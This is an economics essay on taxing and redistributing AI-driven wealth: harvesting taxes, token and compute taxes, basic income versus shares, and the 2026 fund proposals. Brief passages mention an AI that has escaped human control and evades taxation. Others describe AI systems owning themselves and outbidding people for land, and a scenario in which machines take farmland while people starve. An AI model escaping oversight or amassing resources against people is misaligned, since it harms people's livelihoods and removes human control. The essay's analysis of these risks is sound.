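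People also prefer consumption now to consumption later. If they value next year's consumption at β = 0.96 times this year's, their discount rate is about 4%. The model measures satisfaction by the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling adds the same amount. The state then chooses h to maximise the sum over all years of

β^t [ln h + t ln(1 − h)],

and the solution is h = 1 − β, or about 4%. How productive the AI is, and what it wants, make no difference to this rate.

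A 4% tax on capital can take a large share of the year's gain because it falls on the whole stock as well as the year's output. Suppose AI capital worth $100 trillion grows to $110 trillion in a year, after wear and tear and the AI's spending on itself. The state takes 4% of $110 trillion, or $4.4 trillion, which is 44% of the gain. The capital still grows by 5.6%. Paying 340 million Americans $20,000 each would cost $6.8 trillion, so a 4% tax would cover it once the tax base reached $170 trillion, about five times current US national income.

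The exact rate depends heavily on the assumption that utility is logarithmic. If people care more about steady consumption over time than this implies, fast growth justifies taxing more now, since people in the future will be rich anyway. Korinek and Lockwood give an example in which capital grows by 20% a year before tax and the best tax rate on capital is about 11%, which takes roughly two-thirds of the year's gain. The model also represents all of humanity as one average person, so it does not settle how to divide the revenue.

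A more serious difficulty is that the AI in this model controls the entire economy but still pays its taxes. It does not hide capital, move it or change its spending in response to the tax. Weinzierl asks why an AI that had escaped human control would let anyone tax it, and nothing in the model explains why it would. The result makes more sense if people still control the AI. A few very rich owners might then have to pay the harvest, or a non-profit that owned the AI might choose to hand out about 4% a year.

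A harvesting tax could build partly on corporate income tax, which already applies to legal entities that are not people. But companies can currently deduct depreciation and interest, which roughly exempts the normal return on investment, and some debt-financed investments even receive a net subsidy. A harvesting tax would need to fall on the normal return.

### Rents, land, chips, robots and tokens

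Public debate has mostly been about more specific taxes. Fortune (2026) mentions ideas from the billionaires John Arnold and Mark Cuban, including taxes on computing power and on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count to measure and bill for the use of their models. Senator Elizabeth Warren has argued for wealth taxes, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Vinod Khosla want drastic tax cuts for workers.

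| Tax on | What it hits | How people can avoid it or shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| Rents | Profits above the normal return | Present rents as rewards for risk; shift profits abroad |
| Land | The value of sites and natural resources | Dispute how much of a property's value is land |
| Compute | Chips and data centres, or the calculations they perform | Build elsewhere; use more efficient software |
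| Robots | Machines that do physical work | Design or label machines to fall outside the definition |
| Tokens | The use of AI models | Misreport the count; run a private copy of a model |

In principle, rents are the best target, because taxing them does not stop anyone from investing. One way to tax them is a cash-flow tax, which lets a firm deduct the full cost of an investment at once but gives no deduction for interest. Suppose the rate is 40% and a firm spends $100 on equipment. The deduction saves it $40 in tax, so the equipment costs it $60. If the equipment brings in $105 a year later, the firm pays $42 in tax and keeps $63, a return of 5%, the same as without the tax. The state also earns only 5% on the $40 it gave up. If the equipment brings in $150, the state collects $60, which is $18 more than it needed to earn that 5%.

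For this to work, the state must also pay its share when an investment fails, which governments rarely like doing. Otherwise, a start-up that goes bankrupt before making a profit never gets to use its deduction. The state would also collect its money without slowing automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a similar point about an ordinary proportional tax on profits. If automating a task is the most profitable choice before a 40% tax, it still is when the firm keeps 60% of every profit, whereas a fixed charge per robot does change the decision. Leaving the decision unchanged is an advantage for a state that mainly wants money.

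Land is even harder to hide than profit, and nobody can move it abroad, but it may not provide enough income to tax. Growiec and colleagues cite Trammell and Patel's estimate that less than 5% of income goes to natural resources, a share that has been fairly flat. Even a 100% tax on that income would therefore cover less than a quarter of what OECD countries now spend on social policy. Expensive houses add less than their prices suggest. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of a median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of the value is in the building or in being near other people.

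Land could become more valuable if data centres, factories and solar panels compete for it. So could radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites and rare earth deposits, although a heavy tax on deposits could discourage people from looking for new ones. Growiec and colleagues also discuss taxing energy, since electricity use is already metered and every data centre needs power. More efficient chips and software would shrink that revenue, unless people responded by using much more AI.

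Chips and robots are capital that people can keep making, so taxing them discourages investment. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save such taxes for the harvesting economy, and until then would tax only what consumers use, such as a robot that cleans somebody's home. If a bakery's robot and accounting software were taxed too, the taxes would raise the price of bread, and the state would then tax the bread again when it was sold.

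Other models give different results for taxes on robots and AI. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) models a US economy in which automation displaces unskilled workers. It finds that the best robot tax is zero in its baseline case and that the best tax on capital income is small. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers and other cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. Taxes on robots or AI may also push inventors towards tools that help workers instead of replacing them, but according to Korinek and Lockwood, this stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

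A country can collect a tax on tokens where people use AI, even if the model runs elsewhere. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a percentage to the customer's bill, so that a 10% tax on $1 of tokens raises 10 cents. They prefer this to taxing calculations. If a company halves the calculations needed to produce 1,000 tokens, a tax on calculations raises half as much from them, but the revenue from a token tax stays the same.

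Counting tokens is difficult, however. The number of tokens in a sentence varies with the model and the language, and a provider can hide the tokens a model uses for its internal reasoning. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the count, with a standard charge for each type of model as a fallback and inspection of the model's inner workings as a last resort. They rate the token tax as highly auditable, but concede that the first two methods are unsolved problems. They also suggest an international register of advanced chips to catch companies that run open models on their own machines.

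They would also follow Korinek and Lockwood in exempting business use from the token tax. This avoids taxing a bakery's software and then its bread, but a firm that replaces all its clerks with AI would pay no token tax for doing so. The tax would fall on people who use AI directly, and an ordinary VAT could do the same without counting tokens. Taxing business use as well would raise more money, but it would discourage investment and give firms a strong reason to run private models to avoid the tax.

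Michel argues that even a 100% tax on AI would not cover the current US federal deficit, and that trying to impose one would drive AI development abroad. This is a reasonable objection to funding a welfare state from AI taxes today, but it is less relevant to an economy in which AI does most of the work, because the tax base would be far larger.

### Consumption or capital

Growiec and colleagues disagree with Korinek and Lockwood about which tax a state should rely on most. They favour taxing capital, including compute and robots, or giving everyone a share of it, because in the result described earlier, software becomes plentiful and the owners of scarce hardware end up with nearly all the income. A token tax might reduce inequality more than a capital tax at first, because ownership of AI companies is so concentrated. But if AI software's share of national income fell from 20% to 2%, a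 30% tax on it would raise 0.6% of national income instead of 6%.

Larsen and co-authors propose that governments cap the number of robots and the amount of compute, and auction permits to build them. Companies would pay before the hardware existed, which would make evasion harder if the authorities could monitor every place where someone might build it.

Growiec and colleagues accept that a consumption tax would reduce inequality, but expect a tax on capital to reduce it more. A 50% consumption tax takes a third of the purchasing power of someone who spends everything they earn. It takes only about 3% of this year's income from someone who has a huge income and saves 90% of it. Korinek and Lockwood would reply that the saver has only postponed the tax, and will pay it on the whole sum, including the returns, when they spend the money.

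Growiec and colleagues look at how unequal incomes are in a given year, while Korinek and Lockwood look at what people can consume over their whole lives, and both are right about their own measure. The difference matters most if the richest families never spend their fortunes. Under a consumption tax, they could keep reinvesting for generations and own more and more of the economy while paying very little tax.

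Growiec and colleagues do not specify how people decide how much to save, so their comparison cannot be used to estimate how much investment a capital tax would prevent. The lost investment could be large in an automated economy. Suppose capital grows by 10% a year when its owners reinvest everything. If the state taxes those gains at 40% and spends the revenue on consumption, growth falls to 6%. After 20 years, the capital stock is 3.2 times its original size instead of 6.7 times. But people would have received a large payment every year, and many might well prefer that to a bigger economy later.

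Weinzierl also thinks slower growth would be a minor concern in a world of abundance. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits despite the standard theoretical case against doing so, and he suggests that these taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate. That acceptance seems likely to matter more if a few people own most of the machines.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, asks who would really bear the global capital tax that Trammell and Patel favour. In today's economy, workers may bear part of a capital tax, because it reduces investment and so lowers wages. This objection weakens as production depends less on workers, so automation strengthens the case for taxing capital. Korinek and Lockwood also favour taxing capital once AI systems absorb most of the output. A government could follow much of both papers by taxing consumption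 first and then taxing capital more as the labour share fell.

On paper, a state can find the revenue. Taxes levied directly on wages now raise about 14% of GDP in the average OECD country. With consumption at two-thirds of GDP, replacing that revenue through a consumption tax would add about 21 percentage points to the rate. Bastani and colleagues put the current EU average at 19.6%, so the new rate would be around 41%, compared with 28.7% in the member state with the highest rate today. Higher taxes on rents and capital income could reduce the increase, and faster growth would make it easier to bear.

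The calculation assumes that the tax office can see sales, profits and machines, though owners can move some of them abroad. It also assumes that the government wants the money for its people. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a planner chooses the tax rates that are best for everyone and then sticks to them. Growiec and colleagues mention that capital owners would lobby for payments to grow more slowly than their profits, but neither model includes lobbying, elections or a ruler who would rather keep the revenue.

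## Paying people cash or giving them ownership

A government that wants to share the income from automated companies could tax their profits at 40% and hand the money out equally, or it could own 40% of their shares on the public's behalf and hand out the dividends equally. If the companies distributed all their profits and nobody evaded the tax, each citizen would get the same amount either way. Growiec and colleagues find this equivalence in their model but suspect it would not hold in practice. Private owners can gain by hiding profits from the tax office, but shortchanging a public shareholder is harder because every share earns the same dividend, so cutting the public's dividend would also cut their own.

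Cash and ownership also differ in what happens later, when the economy has grown and a different government is in office.

### Who controls the source of the money

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an article for the research institute Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that produces the income. At the weak end, the owners of robots choose to give some money away. Under a universal basic income, people control capital only as voters, by electing politicians who tax and regulate companies. A public wealth fund adds shareholder rights, and it still collects dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives people the shares directly, so they can vote as shareholders and receive dividends without going through the state.

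Universal public services are harder to rank here because they differ from a basic income mainly in what people receive. Norway and Sweden already provide many of them, but a complete version would also cover food and housing.

| Scheme | Who holds the asset | Who decides the payment | If growth speeds up | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Private owners | The legislature | Falls behind unless a law links it to income | Politicians cut it or let it stagnate |
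| Public services | Private owners, apart from public schools, hospitals and so on | The legislature and the agencies that run the services | Improve only if budgets grow or costs fall | Politicians close services, charge fees or underfund them |
| Public wealth fund | The state | The fund's managers, under rules politicians set | Grows with the companies it owns | Politicians change the rules or spend the fund |
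| Basic capital | Individuals | Company boards | Grows with the companies people own | People sell, or the state taxes or seizes the shares |

More direct ownership can bring less influence. A fund with 30% of a company's shares can often decide who sits on the board. Ten million people who each owned a small part of that 30% would find it hard to agree, and most would probably never vote. Trammell and Ho accept that an active, democratically run fund could therefore give citizens more say than individual shareholdings. But someone who dislikes how the state uses its shares can do little except vote for another government, which is also the only remedy available to someone living on a basic income.

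Trammell and Ho also consider an extreme version of basic capital, in which each citizen owns actual equipment and has a device to redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. People could then stop the machines much as workers stop work in a strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous if done badly. Still, the idea highlights how little physical control an ordinary share provides, since a small shareholder in a robot factory can't turn off even one robot.

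If ownership is valuable, a government could pay people cash and let them buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho compare this to the old argument over whether to give poor people money or food stamps. Cash lets people decide for themselves, but they may save too little because they are used to living on wages. A large fund can also invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, and can buy into private companies that they cannot. The strongest argument for giving people shares is that concentrated ownership may harm everyone else, for example if a few owners use their machines to gain political power. Someone who spends all their cash on holidays instead of shares bears only a small part of that harm, so individual choices could leave ownership more concentrated than most people would want.

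### Payments that fall behind growth

A basic income that starts out generous can become trivial without anyone cutting it. If a payment is worth a fraction s of average income and never changes, while average income grows at a rate g, then after t years it is worth

s / (1 + g)^t.

Dividing current US national income equally would give each American about $97,000, and a fifth of that is $19,400. After 20 years of 20% annual growth, average income would be 38 times higher, at about $3.7 million in constant prices. A payment of $19,400 would then be 0.5% of average income. With 2% annual growth, it would still be 13%.

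Indexing means that a law automatically raises the payment in line with a measure such as prices or income. Linking it to consumer prices would keep its purchasing power at $19,400, which might still cover basic needs but would give people no part of the growth. Linking it to average income would keep it at 20% of that income. Growiec and colleagues also consider linking it to capital, which would protect people if income shifted from wages to profits. A payment fixed at half of all capital income would be worth 20% of national income when the capital share was 40%, and 47.5% when it reached 95%.

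Fast growth would also make even short delays costly for recipients. If the government calculated this year's payment from last year's national income and the economy grew by 20%, people would receive a sixth less than intended. With a two-year delay, they would lose almost a third.

Without an index, recipients need politicians to vote for every increase. The US federal minimum wage has no index, and it stayed at $7.25 an hour for more than 15 years after 2009. An index raises payments automatically, so politicians who want smaller payments have to pass a law. That gives recipients some protection, but not from a government willing to pass that law.

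Growiec and colleagues say basic capital needs no index because people's holdings grow with the capital stock. But everyone's holdings grow at the same rate only if everyone saves the same proportion of their dividends. If shares return 20% a year, a quarter of it as dividends, a family that spends its dividends has a holding worth 16 times its original value after 20 years, while a billionaire who reinvests nearly everything has one worth about 38 times. The family is much richer, but its wealth relative to the billionaire's has fallen by more than half.

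People would also need to acquire shares in new companies. A portfolio given out in 1990 would not have included Google, and one given out today could miss the companies that dominate robotics in 2040. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal by Garman (2025) that would require large companies to hand over part of their stock market value to a public fund. The fund would issue equal "supershares" to everyone and would also come to own part of new companies as they grew large. To discourage companies from moving abroad, Garman suggests basing contributions on how much they sell in the country.

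### Why people could not be free to sell

Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate holdings under basic capital, or the scheme would lose its ability to reduce inequality. Suppose everyone receives shares worth $50,000, and each year 3% of those who still have theirs sell them to pay for medical treatment, settle a debt or buy a car. After 20 years, 54% of people would still own their shares, and after 50 years only 22% would. Poorer people face more emergencies that force them to sell, and rich people have more money to buy the shares.

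Russia gave its citizens tradable vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992. Many people, short of cash during very high inflation, soon sold theirs for little, and ownership of the most valuable companies became highly concentrated.

A ban on sales would have to cover loans too, or a lender could give someone $30,000 today in exchange for all their future dividends. Trammell and Ho raise the same problem with a basic income, and note that Americans already can't borrow against their Social Security pensions. The rules would also have to say what happens to the shares when someone dies. If they went to the children, an only child might inherit two portfolios while three siblings shared two. Returning them to a common pool and giving each newborn a new portfolio would keep ownership more equal.

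These restrictions would stop a woman with cancer from taking $50,000 now instead of dividends for the rest of her life, though she might reasonably prefer the cash. They would also prevent people from getting rid of shares in a failing company. In 1994 the economist John Roemer designed a scheme that avoids the second problem, which Growiec and colleagues see as a forerunner of today's plans. People receive coupons that they can exchange for shares in companies or mutual funds. They can swap these shares for others but can never turn them into cash.

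With enough restrictions, basic capital becomes similar to a basic income paid by companies. The remaining difference is that each person has a property right, which a court may defend more firmly than a payment that depends on the annual budget.

### What trials of cash payments have found

No country has adopted a permanent universal basic income, but researchers have tested regular cash payments in several countries. Growiec and colleagues conclude from this research that the payments generally improve people's wellbeing and financial security and do little to discourage work.

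In the United States, the non-profit OpenResearch ran a large trial, partly funded by Sam Altman. It gave 1,000 randomly selected people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and paid 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients of the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work. Excluding the payments, their incomes were about $1,500 a year lower, which offset about an eighth of the $12,000 they received each year. A companion study, *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller and colleagues, 2024), found that stress fell considerably at first, but the improvement didn't last, and after the first year mental health was no better than in the comparison group.

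A German trial gave 107 people €1,200 a month for three years. They were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had low or middle incomes. On average they kept working about 40 hours a week, like the comparison group, and they reported better mental health and higher life satisfaction. Finland's government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years and let them keep the money if they found a job. Over a year mostly in the second half of the trial, they worked about six days more than other unemployed people, but the benefit rules changed during that period, so the cause is uncertain. They also reported higher life satisfaction, but fewer than a third answered the survey.

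These results are useful for a government that wants to help people between jobs, and they weaken the common fear that most people will stop working as soon as they receive some money. But they provide little evidence about an economy without wages, where the effect on work would hardly matter anyway. If machines do nearly all the work, the country loses almost no output when someone stops working.

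The people in these trials also lived in an ordinary economy, where most could earn wages and knew they would need to once the payments ended. A German office worker, for example, had good reason to stay in a job that would still be there in three years. Nobody has tested how people respond when a payment is their entire income and they have no prospect of earning any other.

The trials were also too small to affect prices. Rents don't change if 1,000 people spread across two states receive an extra $1,000 a month, but they might rise if every tenant received it. The money also came from outside, so the trials can't show whether taxpayers would keep funding such payments for 30 years, or what a government would do with the power to stop them.

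### The proposals of 2026

Politicians and AI companies proposed many versions of these schemes in 2026, but none had become law in the United States or Britain by early December.

The most ambitious proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June. It would tax large AI companies by making them hand over 50% of their shares to a public fund within 90 days. The tax would cover companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies that also do other business would have to split off their AI operations. A seven-member commission would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Each year the fund would pay out 5% of its value, partly in cash to citizens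 and partly for purposes such as health care, education and housing.

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. This is consistent with paying out 5% of the fund each year, which would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. To pay everyone $20,000 a year at the same rate, the fund would have to be worth $136 trillion, about 19 times as much. If it grew by 20% a year after payouts, it would get there in a little over 16 years. The scheme could help in a world of explosive growth, but it would not replace many wages at the start, since US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the British magazine Prospect.

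Each new AI company would also have to pay the tax when its sales reached $200 million, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. Start-up investors would know this in advance. An investor who expected the state to take half the shares would need the company's value to grow by about 18% a year to earn 10% a year over ten years. The tax would therefore discourage investment in new AI companies, which a single unexpected levy on existing ones would not.

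The bill has made little visible progress. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that it had no cosponsors, and Roll Call (2026), which covers Congress, said it was unlikely to pass under Republican control. Unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

President Trump has also expressed interest in public ownership, with far less detail. In June he spoke of "giving back something to the public" and promised that people would become very rich. Fortune cites reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, a new kind of savings account for children. In late November, after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as its chief executive, Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in the chipmaker,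 as Mint reported in *‘Maybe I should do it’*. No talks had taken place.

By then the government already owned stakes in 41 companies, including about 10% of Intel. In *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, CBS News quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, who calls the collection improvised and points out that Congress never approved it. The stakes come from separate deals, and no rule pays any of the returns to citizens.

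*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) suggests a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no shares. OpenAI describes the paper's ideas as early and exploratory. Policymakers and AI companies would work out together how to fund the scheme, according to a passage quoted by Futurism. By June OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to support with grants.

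According to reports in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested giving 5% of the company to a government fund if other leading AI companies did the same. The newsletter article *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) cites a later report that Altman had privately denied any such plan, so it is unclear whether the offer still stands or ever existed.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He mentions a basic income, funded by taxing AI companies or raising capital gains tax, and accounts that would give everyone some capital. The company's policy framework, Anthropic (2026), is more cautious. It recommends extending capital accounts towards all working-age adults now, while unemployment is still around 5%, so that the money has time to grow. It includes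 a basic income and an AI wealth fund only as possibilities to study in case unemployment rises above all historical peaks.

Anthropic would let people withdraw money from their accounts to retrain or move to a new city. This makes sense during a temporary disruption, but the people who lost their jobs first would probably empty their accounts first. If wages then did not recover, they would have neither a job nor capital. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts grow slowly and would need to be combined with other support.

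Trump Accounts, which already exist, show how slow that growth can be. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 7% annual return, this grows to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. In *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (2026), the investor Sarah Cannon proposes similar accounts for adults, invested in technology shares.

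Some companies and owners have promised shares without waiting for a law. On 18 October Anthropic said that, if its stockholders agreed, it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which could support charities or pay money directly to particular groups. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half. The company had yet to disclose how it would govern the fund, Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. Elon Musk responded the next day by pledging to give one SpaceX share to every child in America. CNN, in *Elon Musk says he will give a SpaceX share*, valued Anthropic's initial commitment at $48 billion and Musk's at about $10.7 billion. Anthropic's commitment equals a single payment of about $140 per American, and each SpaceX share was worth $146. Donations of this size are welcome, but nobody could live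 on them, and most people would have no right to another.

In August, the British MP Liam Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund, which is not government policy. Under the plan, set out in *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026), the state would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help private companies make profits. Electricity is an obvious example, because some data centre developers have to wait until 2033 for a grid connection. A country without a leading AI company could use such bottlenecks to bargain for a share, but developers would build elsewhere if it asked for too much. Byrne is responding to widespread distrust, and cites a King's College London poll in which 7% of the British public expected the benefits of AI to be shared fairly.

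California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called in June for a national tax on billionaires and a public stake in AI, according to CBS News in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom proposes federal billionaire tax*. Newsom was considering a run for president in 2028 and opposed a California ballot measure to tax the state's billionaires. As governor, he has no power to enact either proposal, since both are federal.

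### When the public's shares lose money

A stake in an AI company is worth little if the company never makes a profit. Prospect objects that OpenAI and Anthropic have brought in tens of billions of dollars while spending hundreds of billions of investors' money, mostly on computers and energy. Anthropic did report a profitable second quarter in 2026, though many observers were sceptical. Demand is also hard to judge because suppliers invest in their own customers. Nvidia has put money into OpenAI, which uses it to buy Nvidia's chips. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

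Shares in profitable companies can also fall sharply. If Sanders's fund lost a quarter of its value, its payment would drop from about $1,030 to $770 per person. Sanders argues that the companies would bear such losses, not the government. This is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but households that relied on the payment would have less to live on. Futurism similarly objects that OpenAI's fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. A fund can soften these swings by basing payments on its average value over several years.

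One good reply to this objection is that broad ownership of AI companies can act as a kind of insurance, a view Growiec and colleagues attribute to Korinek and Lockwood. If AI takes over most work, the shares should do well just as people lose their wages and most need the money. If AI disappoints, the shares do badly, but most people keep their jobs.

But the insurance works only if the fund owns the right companies. AI could replace most workers while competition drives down AI developers' profits. If most of the income goes to the owners of scarce hardware, a fund that holds only shares in software developers could miss most of the gains. Sanders's bill partly avoids this by including data centres and robotics. A fund that owned a small part of every large company would be safer still, since it would also gain when banks, farms and hospitals used cheap AI.

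Cameron argues that Sanders's fund can't provide both money and control for long. Technology companies usually reinvest their profits and pay small dividends, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to pay out 5% a year. If it received no dividends at all, its 50% stakes would shrink to about 30% in ten years, and the public would lose much of its influence. Cameron slightly overstates the problem, because the fund's value could still grow if share prices rose by more than about 5.3% a year, and a shareholder with half the votes could push for higher dividends. But higher dividends would leave the companies less to invest, so the fund would still face a trade-off.

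### Owning the companies and regulating them

A government that owns part of an AI company gains when the company does well, which may make it less willing to impose safety rules or enforce competition law. DeHaven compares such a government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Prospect suggests that Altman might consider giving up 5% of OpenAI a bargain because the company could get lighter regulation, or a ban on Chinese competitors, in return. Norway is a warning, since it built its fund on oil revenue and still issues licences to drill in the Arctic.

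Sanders wants the state to use its ownership to influence the companies. The commission could use its votes to block harmful decisions, and it would have to promote worker welfare and public safety as well as the fund's financial health. Those goals may conflict, since delaying a dangerous model for six months could protect the public but reduce the next year's payment to every household. Cameron asks why a government that wants to regulate AI would not simply pass laws. Laws would apply equally to companies the state did not own, and courts could review how officials enforced them.

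A government could separate its roles as owner and regulator by giving the fund non-voting shares and leaving regulation to an independent agency. This would reduce the risk that officials favour particular companies, but not remove the government's interest in high AI profits. A state that funds a basic income by taxing 40% of those profits has as much to lose from strict rules as one that owns 40% of the shares. A consumption tax, or a fund spread across the whole economy, would make the payments depend less on a handful of AI companies, so the government could regulate those companies more strictly with less risk to the payments.

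## Whether abundance makes a small share enough

Optimists can reply that the details of taxes, funds and shares will hardly matter in a much richer economy. Suppose output per person rises a hundredfold, from $50,000 a year to $5 million. A state that collects 1% of output and divides it equally can then give everyone $50,000 a year, as much as the original output per person.

In a country of 340 million people, 1% of output would be $17 trillion, so even a single owner with twice that income could support the entire population by giving away half. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a blog essay about inequality after AI takes over all work, raises the possibility that a little redistribution and private charity would let even the poor "live like kings".

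All this assumes that $50,000 will still buy roughly what it buys today.

### What the transfer would buy

AI could make legal advice, films and medical diagnoses very cheap, because most of their cost is human work. Food, heating and housing also require land, energy and materials, which are limited and which machines need too. Suppose a person with a budget of $50,000 used to spend 30% of it, or $15,000, on goods that depend on these resources. Those goods become ten times dearer, while everything else falls to a tenth of its old price. The old basket now costs

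10 × $15,000 + $35,000 / 10 = $153,500.

The transfer buys about a third of it. In this example, $50,000 no longer covers the old basket once the scarce goods become just 3.1 times as expensive.

People don't have to keep buying the same mix of goods. Someone who still spent 30% of their money on scarce goods would get a tenth as much of them as before and ten times as much of everything else. They might be better off if the scarce good is a large garden, but not if it is food, because nobody can live on a tenth of the food they used to eat.

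The remedy looks cheap, because $153,500 is only 3.1% of $5 million. In general, if scarce goods made up a share s of the old budget and their price is now m times higher, other prices are d times what they were, and output per head is G times higher, the old basket costs this share of output:

[sm + (1 − s)d] / G.

With G = 100 and d = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Scarce goods in old budget | Their price rises | Cost of old basket | How much of it $50,000 buys | Share of output needed |
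|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 times | $48,500 | All | 1.0% |
| 30% | 10 times | $153,500 | 33% | 3.1% |
| 30% | 100 times | $1,503,500 | 3% | 30% |
| 5% | 10 times | $29,750 | All, with money left over | 0.6% |
| 5% | 100 times | $254,750 | 20% | 5.1% |

If the supply of a good is fixed and the economy keeps spending the same fraction of its income on it, a hundredfold rise in that income raises the good's price a hundredfold. Growth then does not make the good more affordable for someone whose income stays at $50,000.

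The 5% rows may be more accurate for land and minerals. Less than 5% of income currently goes to natural resources, and much of the price of a loaf of bread pays for milling, baking, transport and retailing, all of which automation should make cheaper. But the share going to natural resources could rise if machines needed much more land.

How economists measure the hundredfold growth also matters. They may count the extra output at old prices, even though most of it now sells for a tenth as much. In that case, if the supply of scarce goods did not grow, income per head would be about $650,000 in the new prices, and 1% of it would be $6,500. The old basket would cost 24% of output, slightly more than rich countries now spend on social policy.

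### When scarce goods become dearer

Cheap automated goods do not always push up the price of scarce ones. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with a fixed amount of land and a general resource that people can consume directly or turn into automated goods. Suppose there are 100 units of the resource and people care equally about land and direct consumption. The total rent on land then equals the amount of the resource left after making automated goods. If making them takes 60 units, the rent is 40.

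Suppose the machines then improve and automated goods become cheaper. If people already have most of the gadgets they want, they might spend only 20 units on automated goods, and the rent doubles from 40 to 80. But if they buy so much more at the lower prices that they spend 70 units on automated goods, the rent falls to 30. Land therefore becomes more expensive only if total spending on automated goods falls.

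This usefully corrects the idea that AI must make land expensive, but the model is purely theoretical and its machines need no land. Real data centres and the solar panels that power them take up land, so machines could drive up rents even as people bought more and more gadgets.

### Poor in a rich economy

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing them, and distinguish two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps because they own shares or receive a basic income, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is extremely rich.

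A family whose real income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold can eat well and heat its home, but it has less and less say in what the economy produces. Its security depends on arrangements that it has little economic power to defend. If food prices and rent then rise faster than its income, it can afford less food and housing than before.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two economic routes to absolute disempowerment. AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Markets could also stop maintaining the supply chains that people need, because human customers would account for so little of total spending. A fertiliser factory that loses most of its customers has to spread its fixed costs over the few who remain, and may close. Entertainment could stay abundant and nearly free even then, since it needs little land or material.

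When goods are in limited supply, the first kind of disempowerment can cause the second, because how much a bidder can get depends on their share of total purchasing power. In Song's model, a person's share of the available land is a weighted average of their share of purchasing power and their share of land ownership. With equal weights, a tenant with 1% of the average purchasing power gets 0.5% as much land as the average person, while someone equally poor who owns an average plot gets 50.5% as much. Owning a home could therefore protect people far better than a cash payment of the same initial value, if they could keep the home.

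### Who would outbid people

The most obvious rivals are other people. Trammell and Patel expect the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors to end up owning nearly everything. These owners can eat only so much, but they may still want vast amounts of farmland if it can earn more under solar panels. Firms would usually bid for it on their behalf. If an acre earns $500 a year growing wheat and $5,000 powering servers, a firm can offer the farmer far more than people who need bread can. States might also want land and energy for military AI, although they can set the rules as well as bid.

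AI systems could bid on their own behalf. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some might in effect own themselves. They might not need legal ownership, since a company whose shareholders left every decision to its software could keep reinvesting its profits much as a self-owning AI would.

Whether the winning bidders are people matters a great deal. If human shareholders own the firms, people receive the profits, which a government can tax. Many people could still go hungry if ownership were very unequal. But nearly everyone could go hungry only if people lost control of both the machines and the government, or if the owners allowed it.

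*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which farming becomes less profitable, in region after region, than covering the fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines, and most people eventually starve. They protest, but robots greatly outnumber them and they have no political power left. People starve in this scenario because of their lost political power as well as high land prices, since a government that still answered to them could forbid the conversion of farmland.

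Even Barnett, who thinks wages will probably fall below subsistence eventually, accepts that investments, state support or charity could keep people comfortable anyway.

### AI demand and the price of phones

AI companies are already outbidding consumers for memory chips. Phones and laptops use DRAM, a type of memory that also goes into the more advanced memory used in data centres. Yang and Chang (2026) report in *AI is gobbling up the world's memory chips* that the largest manufacturers turned to AI customers, and that prices nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026. According to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), AI orders and multi-year contracts now take up about half of available capacity.

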